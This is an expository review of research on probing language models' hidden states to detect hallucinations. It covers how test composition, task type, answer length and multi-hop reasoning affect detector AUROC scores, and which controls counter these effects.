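If a model knows nothing about the subject, a probe must get its information from somewhere else. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) looked for the source in 12 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, using PopQA, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions (a set of real Google searches).

In one of the researchers' examples, the question asks for the capital of South Carolina, and the model answers "Columbia" in a longer sentence. They blocked attention to the key words "South Carolina" and "capital" and checked whether the probe's verdict on the answer changed. If it did, they classed the case as question-anchored, meaning that the probe relied on information flowing from the question to the answer. Otherwise, they classed it as answer-anchored.

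Two further tests gave consistent results. Replacing a question's subject with one from another question changed the probe's prediction much more often in question-anchored cases than in answer-anchored ones. In answer-anchored cases, removing the question and giving the model only its own answer had little effect on the probe, so the probe must have been using something in the answer, perhaps a difference between a specific name and a generic guess.

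Question-anchored cases tended to involve popular subjects, and the model answered them more accurately. Answer-anchored cases more often involved long-tail facts. This pattern fits Cheang and colleagues' account, in which information about the subject reaches the last token only if the model has that information. It also helps explain how a probe can work on rare subjects.

The sorting method could also produce this difference by itself. If blocking the question makes the probe more likely to rate any answer as wrong, its rating would change for answers it had rated as correct, but not for those it had already rated as wrong. The first group would then contain more accurate answers and more popular subjects, even if the probe used the same kind of information in both.

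Luo and colleagues also used the distinction to build a better detector. They trained one probe on question-anchored cases and another on answer-anchored cases. A third probe estimates from the hidden state which kind of case it is facing, and its estimate, π, sets the weight of the other two:

risk score = π × (question-anchored probe) + (1 − π) × (answer-anchored probe)

They call this a mixture of probes. A second method, pathway reweighting, strengthens or weakens the attention from the answer to the question before the probe scores the answer. The AUROCs for Llama-3-8B were:

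| Detector | PopQA | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single probe | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Two ordinary probes combined | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Mixture of probes, random weights | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Mixture of probes | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Pathway reweighting | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

The mixture scores three or four points higher than a single probe, and does much worse with random weights. The distinction is therefore useful for detection, whatever explains it. Both methods still need labelled answers from the task, and Luo and colleagues trained and tested them on the same datasets, so the gains might not hold in a different domain.

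The single probe did better on PopQA, which was designed to cover long-tail facts, than on TriviaQA. The gap was between 5 and 17 points for all six models for which Luo and colleagues report detection scores. PopQA also includes well-known subjects, so the contrast between famous and obscure ones may account for part of the probe's high score there. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the probe being generally weak on long-tail facts.

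The probe also scored higher on HotpotQA than on TriviaQA with all six models, the reverse of what Li and colleagues found with Llama-3.1-8B in OpenHalDet.

### Where the right answer ranks

Huang and colleagues offer a possible reason why errors on TriviaQA are harder to detect than errors on PopQA. They looked at cases where a model gave a wrong answer with at least 95% confidence, and checked how highly it had ranked the first token of the right answer.

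| | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, median rank | 6 | 42 |
| Mistral-7B, right answer in top 5 | 46% | 21% |
| Qwen3-8B, median rank | 5 | 16 |
| Qwen3-8B, right answer in top 5 | 56% | 28% |

On TriviaQA, the right answer was often among the model's leading candidates. The model seems to have known something relevant but picked the wrong item, as in an associated error. On PopQA, the right answer was usually much further down, which suggests the model didn't know it. If the model more often recalls something relevant when it makes trivia errors, those errors should be harder for a probe to separate from correct answers, as the scores from Luo and colleagues suggest.

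This evidence is indirect. Huang and colleagues didn't sort the errors by dependence on the subject, and the first token of a name may be a common fragment that ranks highly for other reasons. Their accuracy figures are also inconsistent. They report that the base version of Mistral-7B scored 28.5% on PopQA and 45.1% on TriviaQA but 52.3% on the two together, which is impossible because a combined accuracy can't be higher than both separate ones.

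### From base models to chat models

Cheang and colleagues studied base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. When these models made unassociated errors, they spread their probability over many answers, so the errors could be detected from the output probabilities as well as from the hidden states.

Huang and colleagues compared five base models with their chat versions on 22,267 questions and found that the chat versions made 10 to 35 times as many highly confident errors. On PopQA, those errors were most common for subjects with between 10 and 10,000 page views a month. A chat model can apparently give an answer with very high confidence even when it has learned little about the subject. Semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of repeated answers, was also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones on chat models, with an AUROC of 0.51 compared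 with 0.78 on base models.

Hidden states seem more reliable. Huang and colleagues trained linear probes on three versions of Mistral-7B to separate 2,000 confident correct answers from 2,000 confident wrong ones. The AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.82, depending on the version and layer. That is well above chance but well below the 0.93 that Cheang and colleagues found for unassociated errors in LLaMA.

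Chat models can also say they don't know, which changes which errors a monitor has to catch. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) sorted errors by rephrasing each question up to 30 times. If any version produced the right answer, they concluded the model had the knowledge but applied it inconsistently. If none did, and the model never expressed uncertainty, they concluded the model probably lacked the knowledge or couldn't retrieve it. For the second group, internal signals were more informative than output signals.

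Overall, the detection methods that Kim and colleagues tested gave higher risk scores to responses that expressed uncertainty than to confident errors. Cheang and colleagues' main test used unfinished sentences as prompts, which gave the model little opportunity to decline to answer. A well-trained assistant might decline many of the questions that led to unassociated errors. The monitor would then have fewer easy errors to detect, and its score would fall even if the probe were just as good.

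It is also unclear how far the link between popularity and errors extends to larger models. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured how often models' statements about 600 subjects were correct, with the subjects grouped into three popularity bands. From the least to the most popular band, accuracy rose from 37% to 48% for DeepSeek V3.2 but fell from 69% to 62% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. If a model makes more of its mistakes about familiar subjects, more of them may be associated errors. Cheang and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on completions as short as a name or a date, so their 16% is a poor guide to how common such errors are in a large assistant's longer answers.

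## How the mix of questions in a test inflates the score

When a test mixes familiar and unfamiliar subjects, a probe that mostly detects recall can still score well, because separating familiar questions from unfamiliar ones also separates most of the right answers from the wrong ones. Its score therefore depends heavily on which questions the test contains.

### A worked example

Suppose a test has equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar questions, and the model answers 80% of the familiar ones and 20% of the unfamiliar ones correctly. A monitor gives every unfamiliar question a higher risk score than every familiar one, but assigns scores at random within each group.

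AUROC compares a random wrong answer with a random right one. In this test, 80% of the wrong answers are to unfamiliar questions and 80% of the right answers are to familiar ones, which gives these pairs:

| Wrong answer is to | Right answer is to | Share of pairs | Wrong answer gets the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| an unfamiliar question | a familiar question | 64% | always |
| a familiar question | an unfamiliar question | 4% | never |
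| a question in the same group | a question in the same group | 32% | half the time |

The AUROC is 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.80. If a firm uses the same monitor on questions about its own contracts, all unfamiliar to the model, every pair comes from the same group and the AUROC is 0.50.

The mix can also hide real differences between monitors. A better monitor that scored 0.70 within each group would score 0.86 on the whole test, only slightly above the weaker monitor's 0.80, although it would be far more useful to the firm.

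Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the general formula:

overall AUROC = λ × (AUROC within groups) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between groups)

λ is the share of pairs in which both answers come from the same group. In the example, λ is 0.32 and the AUROC between groups is 0.94. Bulut treats each question as its own group, so λ is zero if a test has only one answer per question, as many do. The score then includes no comparisons between right and wrong answers to the same question.

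*The Detectability Gap* (2026) points out that a detector can score higher on one model than on another, even if it handles each kind of error equally well on both, because the first model makes more of the errors that are easy to detect.

### Three tasks in one score

In RAGTruth, models answer questions from short passages, summarize news articles, and write descriptions of businesses from structured data. The last task, called data-to-text, produces by far the most hallucinations.

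*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule that labels every data-to-text answer a hallucination and every other answer correct. On answers from Llama-2-7B, the rule had an AUROC of 0.71. SAPLMA scored 0.70, and two versions of ReDeEP, then a leading white-box detector on the same dataset, scored 0.73 and 0.75.

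They then scored each task separately:

| Task | Share of answers with hallucinations | ReDeEP | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-to-text | 86% | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Question answering | 52% | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Summarization | 46% | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| All three together | | 0.73 | 0.80 |

Both detectors score higher on the combined dataset than on any of its parts. On data-to-text, ReDeEP ranks wrong answers below right ones more often than not. ReDeEP also scores higher on the combined dataset with two other models, including Llama-2-13B, where it scored 0.82 overall but between 0.53 and 0.67 on the separate tasks.

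A probe can easily detect which task a prompt belongs to. The data-to-text prompts contain JSON, a data format full of braces and field names, and a linear probe on Llama-2-7B's last layer identified them perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. The drop in score within each task suggests that hallucination detectors use cues of this kind, though the probe result doesn't prove that any particular detector uses the format.

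The linear probe's scores of 0.64 to 0.69 suggest that some signal remains within each task, but it may be weak. In another set of runs, Dubanowska and colleagues trained and tested a linear probe on one task at a time, and it scored only 0.56 to 0.60. The detectors also did little better than guessing on datasets they hadn't trained on.

This may help explain why OpenHalDet and PARALLAX disagree about RAGTruth. SAPLMA's scores of 0.70 to 0.78 in OpenHalDet are in the range that task type alone can produce. Hussain and Kantarcioglu, who found almost every detector near chance, describe their RAGTruth sample as news and question answering. If it left out data-to-text, the detectors had no such shortcut to use. (Their results table also lists one method at 0.78 and one at 0.39, both outside the range they give in the text.)

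### Cues in the question

Individual questions can also indicate how likely the model is to fail. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured this with a much smaller model that turns a sentence into a vector. They gave it only the question and trained a classifier on the vector to predict whether LLaMA-3-8B would answer correctly. The small model encodes little factual knowledge and has no access to LLaMA's internals, so the classifier's predictions have to come from features of the question, such as its topic or format.

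HotpotQA contains an obvious cue. Some of its questions ask for a yes or no, or for a choice between two options, so a guess is right about half the time. Seo and colleagues removed these comparison questions and measured the AUROCs again:

| Signal | All HotpotQA questions | Without comparison questions |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Probe on LLaMA's hidden states | 0.81 | 0.73 |
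| Confidence in a one-word answer (SCAO) | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Probe and SCAO combined | 0.83 | 0.76 |

SCAO, the paper's own method, tells the model to answer in one word and computes a confidence score from the probabilities of the most likely first tokens. Without that instruction, a model often starts its answer with "The" or the subject's name, which is likely whether or not it knows the answer. A confidence score can carry little information about the type of question, which may be why SCAO's performance drops less than the probe's.

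The probe still scores 0.73 when the question-only classifier scores 0.55, so it detects more than the question's format. But the classifier is a small model that probably can't detect how familiar LLaMA is with a subject, so the remaining gap could come from that familiarity. The exact numbers also need some caution, because Seo and colleagues report that LLaMA answered 33% of HotpotQA questions correctly overall, but 68% and 85% of the two types that make up the dataset, and these figures can't all be true.

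Comparison questions might also explain some of the surprisingly high HotpotQA scores in other studies. For example, the probe built by Luo and colleagues did better on HotpotQA than on TriviaQA.

How much the cues matter depends on the dataset. In ParaRel, a set of simple factual questions, the only accepted answer for Daniel Bernoulli's field of work is "physics", although he was also a mathematician. A probe can learn that answers to "field of work" questions are often marked wrong. When Seo and colleagues tested on topics that weren't in the training data, the question-only score fell from 0.83 to 0.58 and the probe's from 0.89 to 0.70. Unfamiliar topics also make the test harder in other ways, so the cues may not explain the whole drop. On Mintaka, a set of more complex questions, removing yes/no and numerical questions and using different topics for training and testing lowered the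 probe's score only from 0.77 to 0.73.

There is also evidence that probes can learn something more general from a question. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the hidden states after the model had read a trivia question but before it answered. The probes also predicted success on other kinds of factual questions, in models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, which they wouldn't have done if they had learned only a quirk of one dataset. But because these probes run before the model answers, they give a question the same score whether the model then answers it correctly or not.

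### Several answers to the same question

Sampling many answers to one question removes the differences between questions. Bulut did this using a public set of 128 maths problems, each attempted 256 times by a 7B reasoning model. A probe on the hidden states of the first four tokens had an AUROC of 0.849 when the test combined attempts at different problems. When the test compared attempts at the same problem, using the 22 problems with a sufficient mix of successes and failures, the AUROC was 0.496, no better than guessing.

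Bulut also predicted whether each of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 solutions was correct, using only the model's success on its other attempts at the same problem. This predictor had neither the question nor the solution as input, but its AUROC was 0.873, within the 0.79 to 0.95 range of published probes on reasoning.

In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that information about a question's difficulty appears early in a response, while information about whether the answer is right is concentrated near the end. They tested four measures of certainty on maths and science questions, all based on token probabilities rather than hidden states. In all five models tested, every measure was better at identifying the questions a model tends to get right than at picking out the right answers to a single question. For four of the models, certainty best separated right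 from wrong answers to the same question when measured only on the tokens of the final answer.

A monitor that reads the finished answer may therefore do better than Bulut's probe, but it is less clear whether it needs hidden states to do so. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe that read part of a response before the final answer scored 0.655 on responses to the same question. A classifier that used only the words written so far scored 0.611, a difference within the margin of error.

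### Answer length

Wrong answers are often longer than right ones, so a detector can score well by responding to length. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested this on three question-answering datasets. With Mistral-7B, answer length in tokens had an average AUROC of 0.69, the same as EigenScore and higher than perplexity's 0.64. EigenScore's correlation with answer length was 0.89. With Llama-3.1-8B, length did worse than perplexity, scoring 0.67 to perplexity's 0.78.

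Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, found a weaker signal in answer length than *The Illusion of Progress* did. Length competed well with real detectors when the labels came from word-overlap measures, because those measures penalize long answers. When a language model judged the answers, length ranked last. *The Illusion of Progress* also used a language model as judge, but it counted refusals as hallucinations. Refusals are usually longer than one-word answers, which might explain part of the disagreement.

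Length can also be a real source of errors, because a long summary makes more claims than a short one and so has more chances to get something wrong. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports that, in RAGTruth, 27% of the shortest fifth of one 13B model's responses contained hallucinations, compared with 85% of the longest fifth. But the detectors in that study didn't consistently follow length, so a detector doesn't necessarily exploit a link between length and errors, even when one exists.

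Answer length can also lose its predictive value when the type of question changes. *HalluCXR* (2026) examined AI-written answers about chest X-rays. A model using only length had an AUROC of 0.843, and adding the AI's confidence, the type of query and one other case-level variable raised it only to 0.858. On short, targeted questions, where the answers were all about equally long, the AUROC for length was 0.449.

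Some detectors do pass this check. The one in *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) scored between 0.955 and 0.980 in each of four length bands. It scored 0.865 on the longest tenth of the answers, but there were only 31 of those.

### Using the score to route questions

Knowing which questions are risky is useful in itself. In the worked example, an organisation could have staff check the answer to every unfamiliar question. They would check half the answers and catch 80% of the errors, even though the monitor can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones within either group.

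Routing can also happen before the model writes anything. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained probes on the hidden states before generation to predict success on maths and coding problems, and used them to choose which model should handle a problem. The probes detected a signal that was specific to each model and differed from human ratings of difficulty, so a simple label of "hard" or "easy" would not replace them.

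Zhou and colleagues used certainty to save computing power. Their system generates fewer responses when certainty early in a response suggests the question is easy, then uses certainty near the end to weight each response's vote on the final answer. It was right 79.5% of the time and generated 82% fewer tokens than a simple majority vote over 256 responses, which was right 78.7% of the time.

Routing only works if some questions are riskier than others and the monitor's scores separate them. At the firm whose questions are all unfamiliar, the scores from the monitor in the example would be no help in choosing which answers to check.

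### Controls

The simplest control is to calculate the AUROC separately for each task, question type, topic and length band. This usually needs no new data, although small groups give noisy scores. A stricter version compares only answers to the same question. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim, 2026) reports this score as well as the usual one. It also keeps all answers to a question on the same side of the train-test split, since a detector could otherwise benefit from having seen the question in training. The same-question score covers only questions the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, so it leaves out those the model always fails.

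A question-only baseline is a classifier trained on the same questions and labels as the monitor, but without access to the answer or the model's internals. If it scores almost as well as the monitor, the test provides little evidence that the monitor detects errors. A tougher baseline is a probe on the hidden states at the end of the question, which can also detect whether the model recognises the subject. A monitor that reads the answer should score higher than both baselines.

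When a benchmark supplies ready-made answers, a text baseline should cover the answers too. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's wording comparison, which they also ran on medical and legal questions, scored 0.98 on HaluEval, another benchmark with right and wrong answers in the prompt. Their probe scored 0.96 there, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers.

A metadata-only baseline uses facts about each case, such as the task, prompt format, document type and answer length, but not the content of the text. The rule that Dubanowska and colleagues applied to RAGTruth is a baseline like this with a single input. Bulut built one for maths problems that uses each problem's difficulty rating and topic, a few character and word counts, and the name of the model. Its AUROC on new problems was 0.83, and adding 15 internal signals from early in the response raised that to 0.85. The test had only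 17 problems and two models, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain ran from −0.05 to +0.17, so the internal signals could have added nothing or a fair amount.

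## Why errors in multi-hop answers are harder to detect

To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a model has to identify the singer as Stevie Wonder (the bridge entity) and then recall that his mother is Lula. It can go wrong at either step. If it misidentifies the singer as Michael Jackson, it may answer "Katherine". That answer is wrong, but Katherine is Jackson's mother, so the second step worked normally. A probe that mostly detects whether the model is recalling something may therefore miss the error.

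### How a model links two facts without writing them down

The example comes from *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024). The researchers wrote 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types and gave them to three Llama 2 models, which had to complete each prompt without writing any intermediate steps. At the last token of "the singer of 'Superstition'", they converted the hidden state at each layer into probabilities for the next token and recorded a recall score:

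recall score = log p(first token of "Stevie Wonder")

If the model identifies the singer, the recall score should be higher for "Superstition" than for another song, such as "Thriller". It was higher in about 70% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. To test the second step, the researchers raised the recall score and checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to those it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They did in about 60% of cases. Both effects occurred together in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance.

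The results behind these averages varied widely by prompt type. For up to 23% of the types, both effects occurred more than 80% of the time. Larger models were better at the first step but not the second.

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the layers where six models carry out each step. They used a method called Patchscopes, which copies a hidden state from a two-hop prompt into a separate prompt that makes the model describe the entity the state represents. When Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the bridge entity first appeared around layer 9 of 32, and the final answer around layer 14.

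Biran and colleagues also collected cases where a model answered both single-fact questions correctly but got the two-hop question wrong. In these cases, the bridge entity first appeared around layer 12 in Llama 3 8B. Four of the six models showed a delay, though it was tiny in some of them. The researchers suggest that when the bridge entity appears late, the model runs out of layers that can look up the second fact.

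To test this, they took a hidden state from a later layer and put it back into an earlier one, which gave the model more layers to work out the answer. In up to 66% of the failed cases, at least one such change produced the right answer. They chose the pair of layers after seeing which ones worked, so the result shows that the model often had the information it needed, but not that it could correct itself.

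The steps don't always happen in order. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four steps. On two-step questions, the bridge entity appeared before the answer, as Biran and colleagues had found. On four-step questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the final answer could be read from the last token at layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge entity could be read from the subject's tokens only at layer 5.6. The researchers conclude that early layers recall many related facts at once and that later layers select among them.

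A monitor's designer therefore can't assume that the bridge entity will appear at one fixed layer, or even that the model will settle on a bridge entity before the answer becomes available.

### Failures despite knowing every fact

Some multi-hop errors have nothing to do with a missing fact. Liu and colleagues asked two models each multi-hop question and also every single-fact question it depends on. Their counts give the following failure rates for questions where the model knew every fact:

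| Steps | GPT-J-6B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 41% |
| 3 | 73% | 59% |
| 4 | 81% | 59% |

These cases made up 58% of Llama's wrong multi-hop answers in the study. A monitor that only detected whether the model had learned the relevant facts would miss all of them.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, reproduced the problem in a small eight-layer model. They taught it a large set of invented facts but trained it to combine only some of them. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact was one it had been trained to combine with others, but if it had seen that fact only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance however long they trained it.

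The lower layers formed the bridge entity correctly even when the final answer was wrong, so the error arose in the upper layers. When the model answers a single-fact question, the answer is present by layer 5, and the remaining layers only convert it into output. For a two-hop question, those layers must use the bridge entity to look up a second fact, which they had not learned to do for facts seen only in isolation. The model could also combine those facts when the researchers passed its hidden states through the same layers twice.

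Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found a similar limit using ordinary sentences about 100,000 invented people. Their model answered 97% of single-fact questions correctly but only about 1% of two-hop questions, such as "When was Zinedine's closest friend born?" Adding text that combined facts about some of the people raised accuracy on two-hop questions about them to as much as 76%, even on questions the model hadn't practised, but accuracy for everyone else stayed at 1% or 2%.

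Language models need far more training examples to learn longer chains of reasoning. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained a small model on 20,000 two-hop questions and got almost perfect accuracy. Three-hop questions took about 10 times as many examples and four-hop questions about 100 times as many, mainly because longer chains have more possible combinations of relations. With 20 relations, such as "teacher of" or "instructor of", there are 400 possible two-step chains and 160,000 four-step ones. When the researchers allowed only one relation at each of the first two steps, the model learned four-hop questions from 20,000 examples.

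All three training experiments used small models and artificial facts. Large models learn from text that often mentions related facts together, so the limits may be less severe for them. The failures also concern facts a model recalls from training. Karmim and colleagues cite earlier research in which models could combine facts supplied in the prompt. HotpotQA supplies the relevant passages, so this kind of failure probably explains little of the drop in monitors' scores there.

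How easily a monitor can detect these failures depends on what the model writes instead of the right answer. If the model identifies Stevie Wonder but fails to find his mother and guesses a common name, the error may look like any other guess, and probes detect guesses well. If it instead names someone closely linked to Wonder, the error may look like genuine recall.

### How a wrong first step could go unnoticed

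The "Katherine" answer is probably harder for a monitor to detect because the model recalls a true fact about the wrong person. A correct lookup about the wrong bridge entity should be at least as hard to detect as an associated error on a single-fact question. This is an inference from the single-fact results, and none of the experiments above tests it.

Some assumed numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose a model gets each step right 90% of the time, independently, and any wrong step makes the final answer wrong. A monitor catches 80% of errors at the last step but only 10% of errors made solely at earlier steps. For every 1,000 questions:

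| Steps | Wrong answers | Wrong at the last step | Wrong only earlier | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 80 | 80% |
| 2 | 190 | 100 | 90 | 89 | 47% |
| 3 | 271 | 100 | 171 | 97 | 36% |
| 4 | 344 | 100 | 244 | 104 | 30% |

Missed errors rise from 20 to 240, although the monitor's ability to detect each kind of error does not change. Errors that occur only at earlier steps become more common with each added step, while the number of errors at the last step stays the same.

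The result is sensitive to the assumed 10%. If the monitor caught 40% of the earlier errors, recall would be 61% with two steps and 52% with four. A researcher could measure the actual rate by asking the model separately who sings "Superstition", sorting its wrong multi-hop answers by which step failed, and calculating recall for each group.

A wrong first step can also lead to a right answer. In the MuSiQue question about the currency used where Billy Giles died, a model that places his death in London instead of Belfast will still answer "pound sterling". That matches the answer key, so the response is labeled correct. A probe trained on such labels learns to treat some faulty reasoning chains as correct, which would make it even less likely to flag a wrong bridge entity.

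### When the model writes out its steps

Many models now write out their reasoning before answering, such as "The singer of 'Superstition' is Michael Jackson. His mother is Katherine." The false first sentence has its own tokens, whose hidden states a monitor can read. In a long response, however, the mistake may be hundreds of tokens before the answer. A monitor that reads only the last token may get little information about the mistake, and one that averages over the whole response may dilute the signal from it.

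A step-level detector avoids this by scoring each step separately. In *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) built one for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using questions from MuSiQue and a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They treated each sentence as a step and averaged its tokens' hidden states, giving the last token about 2.7 times the weight of the first. A probe then estimated whether the sentence introduced a false or unsupported claim.

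A step-level score doesn't show whether the reasoning as a whole has gone wrong. "His mother is Katherine" is true of Michael Jackson, so a step-level detector should not flag it, even if the overall reasoning is wrong. A detector may also raise a false alarm on a step that doesn't matter to the answer. If the false-alarm rate is 2% per step and false alarms are independent, a response with 20 correct steps has a 33% chance of triggering at least one.

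Lu and colleagues therefore added a prefix-level detector, which estimates after each step whether the reasoning so far rests on a false claim. It uses the same hidden states plus the step-level score. During training, it pays a penalty if it stays calm when the step-level detector raises an alarm:

penalty = max(0, step score − prefix score)² × (step score)²

The penalty is 0.29 if the step score is 0.9 and the prefix score is 0.3, but zero if the two scores are swapped. The prefix score can therefore stay high after a sound step that builds on a mistake. It can also fall if the model corrects itself. In the examples the researchers plotted, the prefix score rose quickly after an error but fell only after several good steps.

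Their main results were:

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps per response | 23 | 18 | 32 |
| Steps that introduce an error | 39% | 36% | 14% |
| Steps at which the reasoning so far is unsound | 59% | 51% | 28% |
| SAPLMA on single steps, AUROC | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Step-level detector, AUROC | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Prefix-level detector after the last step, AUROC | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

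The second and third rows show how common the "Katherine" problem is in written reasoning. At least 20% of Llama's steps introduced no error but belonged to reasoning that was already unsound. The figure was at least 14% for the other two models.

For Llama and Qwen, the detector is also noticeably worse at judging the finished response than single steps, and users mostly care about the finished response. About 73% of Llama's final answers were wrong, so flagging every answer would be right about 73% of the time. The prefix-level detector was right 78% of the time.

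The detector's performance also depends on where a step falls in the response. On Llama's responses, the step-level AUROC fell from about 0.89 in the first third to about 0.82 in the last. Lu and colleagues suggest that new errors become harder to distinguish as the hidden states carry more of the earlier text. But at a fixed threshold of 0.5, recall rose from about a third of the errors in the first third (other figures in the paper imply less than a quarter) to over 80% in the last. The detector ranks early steps well but scores most early errors below the threshold, so an operator could catch more of them by lowering the threshold for early steps.

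These scores may be somewhat optimistic. Claude 4.5 labelled the steps using information about whether the final answer was correct, and human experts checked only a sample. The researchers also removed responses whose labels broke their consistency rules, including some where the reasoning recovered too suddenly to be plausible. A deployed monitor would have to handle those responses too.

### Tracking the path of the hidden states

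In *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, Alvarez and Baheri (2026) examine how hidden states change from one step to the next. They average the hidden states within each step to get one vector per step, so a response becomes a path through a space with thousands of dimensions. They hypothesize that correct reasoning moves in fairly regular ways and that the first error causes a sudden departure from that pattern.

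They built two detectors. The first, called the teacher, uses the correct labels even when it is being tested. It centres each path on that response's correct steps and keeps the 16 directions that best distinguish first errors from correct steps. It then measures each step's position z, its movement since the previous step, and the change in that movement. Putting these three measurements into one vector φ gives, in the simplest version,

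transport cost of a step = average of ‖φ − Y‖²

where Y stands for the same measurements at each correct step. The name comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. A small neural network turns summaries of these measurements into a probability of error.

The teacher can't be deployed because it needs the answers in advance. The second detector, the student, is a network that reads the hidden states of all the steps, forwards and backwards, and learns to reproduce both the labels and the teacher's scores. Once trained, it needs no labels, but it can run only after the response is finished.

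| | ProcessBench | PRM800K | HaluEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, AUROC | 0.678 | 0.913 | 0.786 | 0.900 |
| Student, AUROC | 0.750 | 0.998 | 0.884 | 0.965 |
| Student, trained only on the other three datasets, AUROC | 0.625 | 0.513 | 0.583 | 0.514 |
| Student, first error located correctly | 34% | 93% | 79% | 97% |

ProcessBench and PRM800K contain maths solutions with a label for each step. The student beats the linear probe on all four datasets when the training and test data match, but does little better than guessing on three of them when they differ. It scores about 0.94 on the model it was trained on and between 0.33 and 0.59 on other models. This drop is unsurprising because each model organises its hidden states differently. The failure across datasets matters more to an organisation that wants to use an existing detector on its own questions.

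Even the in-domain scores may overstate how well the student detects errors. Alvarez and Baheri count every step after the first error as wrong, so within a response that contains an error, a rule that gave each step a higher score than the one before would rank all the steps perfectly. The student processes the steps in order and could learn to rely on their position. None of the baselines in the comparison tests for this.

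One of their measurements is relevant to the "Katherine" problem. In the teacher's reduced space, 84% of first errors fell more than one standard deviation from the correct steps, but only 41% of later steps in the same faulty responses did. Reasoning that follows a mistake can apparently start to look normal again. This fits the proposed explanation for missed multi-hop errors, but the evidence is weak. The researchers chose the directions of the space to make first errors stand out and gave later steps only a quarter of the weight, so the method itself produces part of the difference.

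Alvarez and Baheri also prove that their method can locate the first error if that error moves the hidden states far enough from their normal path. They note that the guarantee no longer holds if the hidden states look the same as in correct reasoning, which could happen when a model correctly recalls a fact about the wrong person.

### Prompts that ask for an explanation

An organisation can change how much reasoning a model writes by changing the prompt. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *From Signals to Transfer* that this also affects the monitor. They gave Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B multiple-choice questions about science and common sense. One prompt asked for only the answer, another for a one-sentence explanation, and a third for longer reasoning. They then trained probes on each set of responses.

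Probes generally did worst on responses with a one-sentence explanation. They did better on responses with longer reasoning, which recovered part of the loss relative to direct answers, and occasionally they did as well as or better than on direct answers. The models' accuracy didn't fall when they gave explanations, so the loss came from probes being worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

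Srey and colleagues suggest that short explanations add stock phrases that are similar whether or not the answer is right. Longer reasoning contains more information about the problem, but it also changes where the answer appears and can dilute the signal when a probe averages over the whole response. Reading the hidden states at the exact words of the answer, as Orgad and colleagues did, might avoid this dilution.

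The pattern was similar on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that need several unstated steps, and on maths problems, except that Gemma's accuracy and the probes' scores both improved when Gemma reasoned about maths. The researchers ran each comparison only once, and their usual split leaves 200 to 250 answers for testing, so small differences could be due to chance.

They recommend direct answers as the default for training probes. That could be the wrong choice for multi-hop questions if written reasoning makes the model much more accurate, because fewer errors could go undetected even if the monitor catches a smaller share of them. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly without reasoning, and the monitor catches 80% of the 400 errors, leaving 80 undetected. If reasoning raises the number of correct answers to 850 but lowers the monitor's recall to 60%, only 60 of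 the 150 errors go undetected.

### Confidence before the answer

Internal signals can still be useful on multi-hop questions. Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, developed a score called Internal Confidence, which estimates whether a model can answer a question before it writes anything. The prompt asks the model to say "Yes" or "No" to whether it can answer accurately. The method then calculates the probability of "Yes" from the hidden states at several layers and tokens and takes a weighted average:

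Internal Confidence = Σ w × P(Yes)

The weights w are largest at the last layer and last token and shrink quickly with distance from them. The last layer gets about 72% of the weight and the layer before it about 27%. The method requires no training.

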